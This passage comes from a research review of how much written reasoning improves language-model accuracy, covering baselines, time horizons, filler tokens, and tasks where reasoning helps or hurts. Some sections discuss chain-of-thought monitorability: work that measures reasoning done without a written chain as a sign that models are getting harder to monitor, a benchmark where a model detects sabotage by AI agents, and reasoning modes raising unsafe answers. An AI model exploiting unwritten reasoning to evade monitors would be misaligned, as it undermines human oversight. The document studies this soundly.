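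Greenblatt then put together a set of 907 problems that the model was less likely to have memorised. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, a competition for American middle schools, about 250 from Hungarian high school contests, and about 40 from a recent Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) held after the model's training data ended. Most of the sources do not put the answers next to the problems, so a model trained on these documents would have had less chance to learn which answer belongs to which problem. On this set, the success rate of Opus 4.5 fell smoothly as difficulty increased. Greenblatt still considers it plausible that some contamination affects the results. He also expects more than 2% of his answer key to be wrong, mostly because of errors in extracting the problems from PDF files.

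Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of these problems without reasoning and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of it, so reasoning raised its score by about 45 points. On the older competition sets, a baseline of 80% to 90% would have limited the gain to at most 10 to 20 points. Someone who tested only on those sets might have concluded that Opus 4.5 hardly needs written reasoning for competition math.

Keeping a test set out of training data takes continued effort, because later models may train on whatever researchers publish. Greenblatt and Ward et al. both withhold their data from publication and share it on request.

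### Unfamiliar formats

Other problems lower the baseline. Ward and colleagues point out that being forced to give a short answer may be unusual for a reasoning model, and that better prompts might bring out more ability. They therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what models can do without written reasoning.

Greenblatt's baselines for different models on the 907 problems suggest that this could matter.

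| Model | Solved without reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1% |

GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model, but without reasoning it scored about the same as GPT-4.1, an older model with no reasoning mode. OpenAI's training between the two models may have added almost nothing to what the model can work out internally, or GPT-5.1 may have been capable of more but handled the format badly. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Putting "Answer:" in the user's message probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5.1's score, since Greenblatt did the same with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest.

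Models from before about 2022 had little or no training in following instructions, so they depend on examples to recognise what the user wants. With too few examples, an old model can get questions wrong that it could have answered with more, which makes later progress look faster than it was.

### Asking for a justification after the answer

A small change to the prompt can raise the baseline even when the model writes nothing extra before its answer. Sin and colleagues compared ordinary direct answers with answers given under the instruction "State the final answer immediately as 'Answer: [X]', then justify it." The software can stop the model right after the answer, before it writes the justification.

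The new instruction gave higher accuracy in 84.62% of the 117 combinations of 13 models and nine benchmarks, with a mean relative improvement of 15.57%. The relative figure makes the gains look larger than they are, because many of the baselines were very low. Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, went from 1.44% to 2.88% on one set of HMMT problems. That is a relative gain of 100%, but it works out to only about six more problems solved out of 416. The published differences average about 2.1 percentage points across all 117 combinations.

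Some gains were much larger. Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 19.8% to 28.7% on AMC 8, the AMC contest for the youngest students. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the average gain was 4.3 points, and half of that came from two Qwen models that gained 15 and 13 points. Those two models barely changed on MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice test, so something specific to GPQA or its prompt may have been lowering their baseline scores. Accuracy sometimes fell, for instance by two points for Gemma-3 27B on GPQA.

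The justification comes too late to affect the answer, but the model reads the request for it before answering. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model already computes some of what it will need for later tokens while it produces the current one. When the prompt asks for a justification, part of this preparation may influence the answer. To test whether any additional request would have the same effect, they also asked for other kinds of text after the answer. Average accuracy on GPQA was 32.6% with a request for a summary, 34.5% with a request for a confidence rating and 35.9% with a request for a justification, and the order was the same on two other benchmarks. The content of the request therefore seems to matter, though the differences are small. These results don't show that preparation is the reason, since a request for a justification might just signal that the question calls for care.

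Wei and colleagues saw no such benefit in 2022 when they prompted the model to give its reasoning after the answer. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Sin and colleagues' average gain on the grade-school problems of GSM8K is only about 0.2 points.

Training can raise the baseline further. Sin and colleagues had ten open-weight models write justifications for the known answers to about 3,500 math problems, then trained each model on its own justifications. The training left out the answer tokens, so it never directly rewarded a correct answer. The trained models beat the original direct answers in 91.11% of combinations and the prompt alone in 73.33%, the latter including some science questions unrelated to the training problems.

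A model's success rate when it answers directly depends on how much effort has gone into improving the prompt. If the prompt is weak, the measured effect of reasoning is too large by the amount that a better prompt would have raised the direct-answer rate.

The result also suggests a more informative baseline. Sin and colleagues note that a prompt such as "Think step by step" changes two things at once: the model reads an extra instruction, and it has its own reasoning in front of it when it answers. Comparing this with a plain direct answer mixes the two. Asking for the same explanation after the answer makes it possible to split the total:

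p₁ − p_direct = (p₁ − p_after) + (p_after − p_direct)

Here p_after is the success rate when the model is told to answer first and explain afterwards. The first bracket is closer to what the reasoning text contributes, although the two instructions still differ in wording. The second bracket is the gain from the instruction to explain. If Llama-3.3 70B scored 70% on AMC 8 with reasoning (an invented figure), the total effect would be 50 points, with 9 from the instruction and 41 from having the text before the answer.

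If a researcher tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that prompt's advantage will be luck. The researcher can avoid counting this luck by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the baseline on another. The condition with reasoning needs the same amount of prompt tuning, since otherwise the comparison favours the condition that was tuned more.

### Time horizons

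A baseline of 45% on one set of problems is hard to compare with a baseline on another. A time horizon puts models on a common scale, based on how long a person would need for the tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it to track progress on software and research tasks, with no limit on the models' reasoning. Other researchers have since applied the method to answers given without reasoning.

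Each task first gets a human time t, the time a suitably skilled person typically needs. The model then attempts all the tasks, and the researcher fits a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. With h = 3 minutes and b = 1, the model would solve 75% of one-minute tasks, 25% of nine-minute tasks and 10% of 27-minute tasks. The minutes describe the tasks, while the model itself answers within moments.

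A time horizon applies to a particular collection of tasks. When METR changed its collection in January 2026, it acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how many minutes a typical AIME qualifier would need for each of the 907 problems. Repeating each problem five times in the prompt raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. With this repetition, it solved about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes, so its time horizon for math without written reasoning was somewhere in that range at the end of 2025.

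Among problems of this length, Opus 4.5 correctly answered how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, but not how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. The method also requires enough tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. Greenblatt left GPT-3.5 and two small Claude models out of this analysis because he had too few problems that take under half a minute, and he doubted that the time estimates meant much at that length.

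Ward and colleagues extended the approach to 43 benchmarks covering math, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and AI safety. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). For some benchmarks they had records of how long people took, and for others they ran small trials with people who could use a calculator, pen and paper. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times, given examples of real ones.

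They also measured difficulty without relying on how long humans take. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini attempted each question eight times, and they used the length in tokens of its shortest successful chain of thought as the difficulty. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved, and they report that other models rarely solved those without reasoning anyway.

| | Human time | o3-mini tokens |
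|---|---|---|
| Horizon of GPT-5.5 | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Doubling time | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval | 167 to 691 days | 341 to 571 days |
| Projection for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Projection for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

The intervals come from repeating the calculation 10,000 times with random selections of benchmarks, questions and runs. For human time, the calculation also varies the times to allow for errors in them. It doesn't allow for errors in the o3-mini tokens, which is one reason their interval is narrower.

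Ward and colleagues compare their 373-day doubling time with the 182 days that METR had found for software tasks with reasoning. The two trends were similar until GPT-4 and then separated, which they attribute to written reasoning producing most of the gains since then. If the two rates are comparable, the ratio of the horizon with reasoning to the horizon without it doubles about once a year. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks are so different. Still, it shows how models can depend increasingly on written reasoning for the hardest tasks they can do while depending on it less for any fixed set of questions.

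### Objections to the trend

Readers of these results questioned the human times because many of the benchmarks with the most influence on the trend have only Claude's estimates, not measured times. Using only questions with measured times gives a horizon doubling time of 349 days, close to the original 373, so Claude's estimates do not seem to have distorted the central figure. But the interval becomes much wider, from 166 to 1,883 days, or roughly six months to five years.

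Another objection is that the data contain few long tasks. Only one of the short-answer benchmarks behind the main trend has questions that typically take people more than half an hour. In that benchmark, the model reads a record of what an AI agent did and judges whether it committed sabotage. The score is the share of sabotage cases the model catches when allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, which is a different kind of measure from a success rate on math problems. This probably explains why Claude Opus 4.7, without reasoning, did well on tasks of under a minute and tasks of about an hour, but poorly on tasks of about five minutes.

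Ward and colleagues replied that the full collection contains many tasks longer than half an hour, and that adding them changes the trend only slightly. They also recalculated the trend with each benchmark left out in turn. The sabotage benchmark was among the most influential, but leaving it out did not materially change the doubling time or its uncertainty.

These replies give good support to the finding that the horizon has grown, though the rate remains uncertain. They give less support to the results for long tasks. Most of the added long tasks involve writing code or using tools over many steps, where a model can most easily reason within its output. Leaving out benchmarks also cannot show what the model would do on types of long task that the collection lacks. The projection of 25 minutes by 2030 falls in a range that currently has almost no clean data.

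The horizon also reflects knowledge as well as reasoning. Some of the benchmarks test factual recall, and a person may need minutes to work out something that a model can recall. For this reason, Ward and colleagues accept that their measure tracks reasoning imperfectly. They also stress that it estimates how much a model *could* work out without writing anything down, and that models often write out reasoning they don't need.

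### Perplexity and performance without reasoning

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first and largest, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and the result is a base model. Later training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and reasons. Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts text that it did not train on. For a text of N tokens,

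log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

This is the cross-entropy that Hatamizadeh and colleagues' training method reduces. Perplexity is the exponential of this number. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Better text prediction should plausibly raise the no-reasoning baseline. A base model makes each prediction in one forward pass, and a lot of text gives results without the steps. For example, a document may state the total of a bill without the calculation, or the winner of an election without the count. To predict these results well, the model has to recall them or compute them internally, and it needs the same abilities to answer a question without written reasoning.

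In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used performance without a chain of thought as one measure of how hard a model is to monitor. They found that models with lower base-model perplexity perform better without one, and that some changes in architecture also help. Their other measure was controllability, the degree to which a model can control what appears in its chain of thought. They found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase it. They call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that OpenAI's models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

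*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gave OpenAI's internal perplexity figures and proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

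If the link to performance without reasoning holds at this pace, the doubling time of 373 days may already be out of date. Ward and colleagues fitted it to models released over seven years, nearly all of which fall in the slower period. But the perplexity figures are for code from one company, and nobody has established how many minutes a given drop in perplexity adds to the time horizon on math or science questions.

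In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, posted on the forum LessWrong on December 5, draganover (2026) brought together the evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had released. The post reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. It also argues that improvements in perplexity consistently lead to better performance without reasoning. The correlation alone can't establish this, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, with more training data, and any of these could improve performance without reasoning. More training data also gives models more opportunities to memorise test questions.

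The post also argues that changes in architecture can add to the effect of perplexity, and gives the looped design that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses as an example. Two models with the same perplexity could then have different no-reasoning baselines. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues want companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow.

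## Where reasoning helps, adds nothing or does harm

Written reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Greenblatt's competition problems by about 45 points. In Kojima and colleagues' test of everyday knowledge, written reasoning lowered a model's score by four points. The models and prompts also differed, but much of the variation in published effects comes from differences in the kind of task.

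### Mathematics and logic against other tasks

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three research conferences for experiments that compared a prompt for reasoning with a prompt for a direct answer. They found 110 papers with 1,218 such comparisons. On average, reasoning added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

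Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on the harder MATH dataset, but made little or no difference on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. On the knowledge test MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. The equals sign is less useful for predicting the gain, because it appears in the output only after the model has started to calculate.

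To find out why calculation benefits, Sprague and colleagues split the work into a plan and its execution. The model first turned a word problem into a short Python program, or a logic puzzle into formulas. It then either answered directly from this plan or worked through it step by step. For many models and datasets, most of the gain came from working through the steps rather than from having the plan. Giving the plan to a Python interpreter or a logic solver usually did better still. Written steps therefore seem to help mostly by keeping track of intermediate results, as expected from the limit on sequential computation in a forward pass, and questions about everyday knowledge have few such results to track.

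### Models with a reasoning switch

Sprague and colleagues studied models that had to be prompted to reason. With later models that have a reasoning setting, researchers can compare answers with and without reasoning, using the same network and the same question.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning helps three small Qwen3 models act as judges. The judge read a prompt and two responses and chose the better one, and its choice was checked against a reference label. On all three benchmarks, reasoning helped most when the responses were about mathematics or code. It helped little with safety and knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the individual cases the researchers examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify steps and did harm when it introduced irrelevant considerations. The difference between calculation and other tasks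 therefore also appears when a model only has to evaluate responses.

Other comparisons cover a wider range of tasks, including the 2024 AIME math contest (*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, 2025), multiple-choice questions for actuaries (*ActuBench*, 2026), and questions about persuasion dialogues, such as what the speakers believe and intend (*PerSo*, 2026).

| Task | Model | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
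|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*) | Qwen3-8B | 24% | 63% | +39 |
| Actuarial questions (*ActuBench*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 98% | +13 |
| Beliefs in dialogues (*PerSo*) | Qwen-3.5 397B | 80.5% | 79.0% | −1.5 |
| Intentions in dialogues (*PerSo*) | Qwen-3.5 35B | 73.75% | 66.5% | −7.25 |

Reasoning raised scores on the actuarial questions by an average of about 3.5 points across six models, at about two and a half times the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 gained by far the most, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost two points. On one type of dialogue question, reasoning raised the largest Qwen-3.5 model's score from 41% to 48.75%. *PerSo* attributes the difference between question types to ambiguity: reasoning helps when the model has to infer something from the text, but not when the text states it openly.

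Whether reasoning appears to have an effect can depend on the measure. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individual people had answered a survey. Reasoning made each prediction 3 to 21 times slower but changed accuracy, which counts only exact matches, by two points at most. The correlation between predicted and real answers also reflects how close the wrong predictions were. When the models had the most information about each person, reasoning raised this correlation in every configuration, in one case from 0.504 to 0.590.

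Counts of wins and losses also need to be compared with chance. If reasoning made no difference, models would do worse with it in about half the cases by chance alone. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports that models did worse with reasoning in 36% to 57% of cases on simpler sentiment tasks, such as telling a favourable film review from an unfavourable one, and in 14% of cases on recognising complex emotions. The range for the simpler tasks is close to what chance would produce, while the 14% suggests a real benefit.

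### Asking for reasoning when the model already reasons

A model may still write out reasoning when its reasoning mode is off. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens with the mode on and 4,062 with it off. Its 39-point gain therefore measures the benefit of long reasoning over shorter reasoning. If the model had to answer immediately, it would probably score below the 24% it got with the mode off, and the effect of reasoning would be larger than 39 points.

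Asking a model to think before answering can have little effect for the same reason. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared the instruction "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly. The researchers asked each of the 198 hardest questions in the science test GPQA, a set known as GPQA Diamond, 25 times per condition.

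| Model | Built-in reasoning | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | +13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | no | +4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | yes | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | yes | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | −3.3 |

The last three rows measure only the effect of an added instruction to reason, not the effect of reasoning itself. When a user tells o4-mini to answer directly, it leaves the explanation out of its visible reply but still reasons beforehand, so both conditions include reasoning. An instruction to reason can become useless because developers have already trained the model to reason without it. Many of the models without built-in reasoning also wrote short reasoning when Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction either way, so a comparison with that default would understate the effect of reasoning.

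Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 trials. Asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to reason lowered this score by 17.2 points, even though such requests generally raised average accuracy in models of this kind. Rare errors lower the score sharply, because a model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only a 78% chance of getting it right in all 25 trials, and at 95% the chance is 28%. Reasoning can thus correct many answers to hard questions while causing occasional errors on easy ones, which matters to a user who needs a correct answer every time.

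### Comparisons at equal length

The reasoning effect does not account for differences in computation. A model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning does far more computation than one that answers at once. Sprague and colleagues note that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount, for instance by combining several direct answers.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers with and without written reasoning at equal numbers of tokens. The researchers used a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its larger model R1. In one condition, the model reasoned as usual and then wrote out a solution. In the other, the researchers supplied a reasoning block containing only a sentence saying, in effect, that the thinking was finished, and the model went straight to its solution. They cut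 off any response that reached the token limit and made the model give a final answer.

On problems from the 2023 AMC contest, with about 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% with the ready-made block and 28.9% with its usual reasoning. At around 3,500 tokens, the usual reasoning scored higher. The cut-off probably explains much of this reversal, because a model that normally reasons for thousands of tokens is still exploring after 700, while a plain solution may be nearly complete.

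Despite the paper's title, both conditions include written reasoning, because the solution itself works through steps before giving the answer. The experiment shows that a long search is an inefficient use of tokens when they are limited, but not that the model can do without written steps.

Ma and colleagues also measured how often at least one of several attempts was correct. Once the model had two tries, short attempts overtook long ones of the same total length on this measure, even at 3,500 tokens. If a model has an independent 30% chance of success on each try, four tries give it a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. The extra attempts help a user who can recognise the correct one. Software can check formal proofs, and on two benchmarks of such proofs the short version did as well as the long one with less than a third of the tokens. Most questions have no such check, so a user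 with four different answers still has to choose between them.

### Where reasoning does harm

Deliberation can make people worse at some tasks, such as recognising a face when they try to put into words how they do it. The 2024 paper *Mind Your Step (by Step)* used such findings to predict where reasoning would hurt models. Prompting models to reason lowered their performance in implicit statistical learning (picking up regularities from examples without knowing the rule), visual recognition, and classification by patterns that have exceptions. On tasks where thinking in words helps people, reasoning left models' performance unchanged or improved it. The parallel helps identify tasks where reasoning may hurt models, but it doesn't show that the cause is the same in people and models.

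Reasoning can also make models worse at following exact instructions. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested models on 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a fixed number of words or no commas. Five Qwen3 models lost 0.55 to 3.52 points with reasoning on. Of four Hunyuan models from Tencent, three gained 1.5 to 3.3 points, and Hunyuan-7B scored the same with reasoning on or off.

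The score stayed the same even though Hunyuan-7B's result changed on 23.5% of the prompts, about half from fail to pass and half from pass to fail. Any small change to the input would probably affect some results in this way, since one stray comma can turn a pass into a fail. But the direction of the changes varied with the type of requirement. Reasoning helped with requirements that take planning or counting across the whole response, and hurt with those that depend on exact local form. In Qwen3, the average changes were +5.3 and −8.5 points, respectively.

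Senthil Kumar sorted the requirements into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which exaggerates the contrast for Qwen3. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test because the sorting did not use their results. All four gained 10.6 to 20.1 points on the planning group and lost 5.3 to 9.6 points on the exact-form group.

Part of the loss comes from longer final answers, which leave more room for error. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the Qwen3 loss on exact form shrank from 8.5 points to about two. The other six or so points still count as an effect of turning reasoning on, because reasoning makes the answers longer.

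Reasoning can also make a model less safe, which a developer who measures only the gains in mathematics would miss. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the share of unsafe answers rose with reasoning in all four Qwen3 models tested. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose from 47.1% to 52.8%, from 31.7% to 40.8%, from 16.4% to 18.9%, and from 18.3% to 20.0%. The last increase is small enough to be due to chance.

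Researchers sometimes have to decide whether a change in a model's answers counts as harm. People who hear "Some boys play" usually conclude that not all of them do, although the sentence would be literally true if all of them did. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded whether models chose the everyday or the literal reading of such sentences. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 28.2 percentage points less often, and the everyday reading of "or" (one or the other, but not both) 36.4 points less often. Of 40 open-weight models, 30 became more literal about at least one of the two words, and four moved the other way. Yet reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on figurative language by 10.7 points and on indirect answers to questions by 17.5. A literal reading of "some" is a fault in casual conversation, but it may be what a user wants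 in a logic exercise.

The effect also depended on how long the model reasoned. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after 128 tokens of reasoning, it chose the everyday reading of "some" 37.2 points more often than without reasoning. After 512 tokens it did so 5.1 points more often, and after 1,024 tokens 21.8 points less often. The model tended to accept the everyday reading early in its reasoning and reject it later. Testing only one length could have shown an effect in either direction.

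Conclusions are harder to draw when the model chooses how long to reason. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models had no consistent advantage on questions about what other people know and believe, and that wrong answers were concentrated among the longest responses. The paper concludes that prolonged reasoning is counterproductive on such questions. But hard questions tend to draw longer responses, which could produce the same pattern. Stopping the reasoning at set points, as Kou and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

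### Cases that only look like harm

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 findings from policy research. Some of the findings contradict what most people expect. For example, when a daycare centre introduced fines for late pickup, parents came late more often. The models had to say whether a policy increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. Prompting them to reason step by step, rather than just asking the question, raised accuracy by 26.7 points on the unsurprising findings and by 13.8 on the counterintuitive ones.

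Reasoning helped in both groups, although the paper calls this a paradox. Accuracy on the counterintuitive findings rose from 70% to 83.8%, but there were only eight of them, so a few unusual cases could have shifted the result a lot. The plain question also didn't forbid reasoning, so this is another comparison between requested reasoning and a model's default behaviour.

Long chains of exact steps are a second case. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave models puzzles in which they had to rearrange a row of items by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. The decline fits a curve in which errors become more likely with every step:

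P(correct) ≈ exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

Here d is the number of swaps. With a constant error rate of 2% per step, GPT-4o would still solve about 55% of the 30-swap puzzles. The squared term accounts for the rest of the drop and brings the success rate to one half at about 22 swaps.

Guo and colleagues say that extended reasoning causes these failures. Their experiment can't show that, because it never made the model answer without reasoning. Its five conditions differed in features such as a hint about the right number of steps, encouragement to write more, or access to a program that solves the puzzles. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the program raised success rates from 17–42%, depending on the model, to 76–94%. Using a program is clearly better than reasoning through such a puzzle, but an immediate answer to a 30-swap puzzle might well be right less than 34% of the time, in which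 case the reasoning effect would be positive.

Studies that compare reasoning with answering directly show that reasoning can help models keep track of information. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), reasoning substantially improved accuracy when models counted records scattered through a long text. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could follow what each character in a story believed about an object's location. Models trained to write out the state of affairs after every step answered 86.6% of the questions correctly. As models wrote out the state less often, accuracy fell to the level of models that did not reason, but not below it.

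### Ceilings, floors and the choice of test

If p₀ is the success rate without reasoning and p₁ the rate with it, the reasoning effect cannot exceed either 1 − p₀ or p₁.

The first limit on how much reasoning can help is the maximum score, which GPT-6 Astra has nearly reached on grade-school problems. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored practically the same with and without reasoning on four character-level tasks that it had almost mastered. Results like this show that a model doesn't need reasoning for those items, but leave open how much it would need on longer or harder items of the same kind.

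The second limit is a floor on scores. In Guo and colleagues' puzzles of more than 50 swaps, the success rate was only 8% even when the prompt gave the right number of steps, so reasoning of that kind could have added at most eight percentage points. The floor is higher on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that guesses at random scores about 25% with or without written reasoning, so the comparison shows no effect however much the model writes.

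As models improve, questions move from the floor to the ceiling. The figures below are invented.

| Questions | Older model, without → with | Effect | Newer model, without → with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% → 88% | +48 | 90% → 98% | +8 |
| Medium | 5% → 40% | +35 | 30% → 90% | +60 |
| Hard | 0% → 5% | +5 | 2% → 50% | +48 |

A researcher who uses the easy questions year after year would see the effect drop from 48 points to 8 and might conclude that reasoning no longer matters much. On the hard questions, the effect rises from 5 points to 48, and on all three sets together it rises from about 29 to 39. Each figure applies only to the questions it was measured on. Real models probably show the same pattern, since the time horizon without reasoning has grown more slowly than the horizon with it.

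The reasoning of the newer model has not become worse on the easy questions either. If reasoning never spoils a correct answer, it rescues 48 of the older model's 60 failures per hundred questions and eight of the newer model's ten, which is 80% in both cases. This share is the probability of sufficiency, which under that assumption equals

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

On this measure, some real results look similar even though the gains differ in size. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 45 points on Greenblatt's competition problems, a share of 83%, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 13 points on the actuarial questions, a share of 87%.

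When a model already answers almost every question correctly, the formula depends on a handful of questions, some of which may have a wrong answer in the key. The result can then be negative if reasoning turns a few correct answers into wrong ones. The formula also treats all failures alike, although the questions that a strong model still fails are usually the hardest in the set. A table of success rates with and without reasoning at each level of difficulty avoids these problems and shows which questions left room for reasoning to make a difference.

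## What in the prefix does the work

The reasoning effect measures the gain from written reasoning as a whole, but it doesn't show which property of the text produced it. The three lines about the raspberry bush could have helped a model in different ways:

- Their content may have helped, for instance by supplying the 120 for the next step.
- Their length may have helped, because the network could use the extra forward passes to work on the problem whatever the tokens happen to be.
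- The last line, "120 + 67 = 187", already states the answer, so the model may only have to copy it. This is answer leakage.

To separate these sources, researchers measure success rates in conditions that lie between an immediate answer and full reasoning. Let p_filler be the success rate after irrelevant text of the same length, and p_stripped the rate after reasoning that no longer states the answer. Then

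p₁ − p₀ = (p_filler − p₀) + (p_stripped − p_filler) + (p₁ − p_stripped)

The brackets stand for extra forward passes, content and the stated answer, in that order. The equation always holds, but the size of each bracket depends on the order in which a researcher adds the three components. For example, stating the answer adds a lot to a row of dots but little to a complete derivation.

### Early tests of filler tokens

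Filler tokens, such as dots or counting, give a model more forward passes but no information about the problem. Wei and colleagues saw no gain from dots in 2022. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested dots more thoroughly, using an Anthropic model of 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests. They replaced the model's reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains it had written for the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any test and fell slightly on some.

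These results left open whether transformers cannot use filler or had never learned to. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a tiny four-layer transformer on a puzzle, 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model must determine whether any three of them add to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. With 12 strings in the list, models that had dots before the answer reached 100% accuracy, while those that answered at once reached 66%, close to guessing, even though they trained for five times as many steps.

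Dots can help here because the puzzle splits into parts that don't depend on each other's results. At each dot, the network can add one pair of strings and check whether a third completes the triple.

On a second puzzle, the best models reached 95.1% with written reasoning, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither. Filler therefore raised the score by 14.9 points, 91% of the 16.4-point gain from reasoning.

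The models learned to use the dots only from suitable training data. In the successful 3SUM runs, half of the training examples contained dots and half contained written-out sums of pairs. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models without filler. Models trained on reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier results also failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

Filler also has a theoretical limit. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer with filler still can't solve problems outside TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if their components can take majority votes. Long enough written reasoning can go beyond this class because it feeds intermediate results back into the network. Filler tokens can't carry such results because they are the same for every question.

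### Filler and repetition in recent models

Greenblatt found in December 2025 that many recent models benefit from filler without special training. He used the same 907 competition problems as for his baselines, and the model still had to answer immediately. One condition added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, and another repeated the problem five times.

| Condition | Solved by Claude Opus 4.5 |
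|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 45.2% |
| Dots as filler | 50% |
| Counting to 300 | 51% |
| 300 words of placeholder Latin | 51% |
| Problem repeated five times | 51% |
| Up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning | 90.6% |

In a paired test, the gain from counting had a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁷. Performance rose smoothly as Greenblatt added filler or repetitions, but often fell when the filler was very long.

The prompt described the filler as extra space for the model to process the problem. A reader wondered whether this wording, rather than the filler, had improved the answers by signalling that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt varied the wording and found that it made almost no difference, but the improvement required the filler.

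Repetition worked on more models than counting did, especially among the weaker ones. One possible reason is that the network can use only earlier tokens as context for each token. It processes the first sentence of a problem before it reaches the question, but when it processes that sentence again in the second copy, the question is available. Repetition is therefore more than filler, even though it adds no new information.

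Repetition raised the time horizon without reasoning by a factor of about 1.3 among models able to use it. Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and he could not tell whether filler and repetition help with anything else.

### What share of the gain filler reproduces

For Opus 4.5, the calculation is

(51 − 45.2) / (90.6 − 45.2) = 5.8 / 45.4 ≈ 13%

Filler reproduced about one eighth of the gain from reasoning. The other seven eighths may not all come from the content of the reasoning, because the filler and reasoning conditions also differ in other ways.

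Counting and reasoning did not use the same number of forward passes. Counting to 300 takes several hundred tokens, whereas the reasoning could run to 12,000. Greenblatt could not close this gap with a longer count, because too much filler made the model perform worse.

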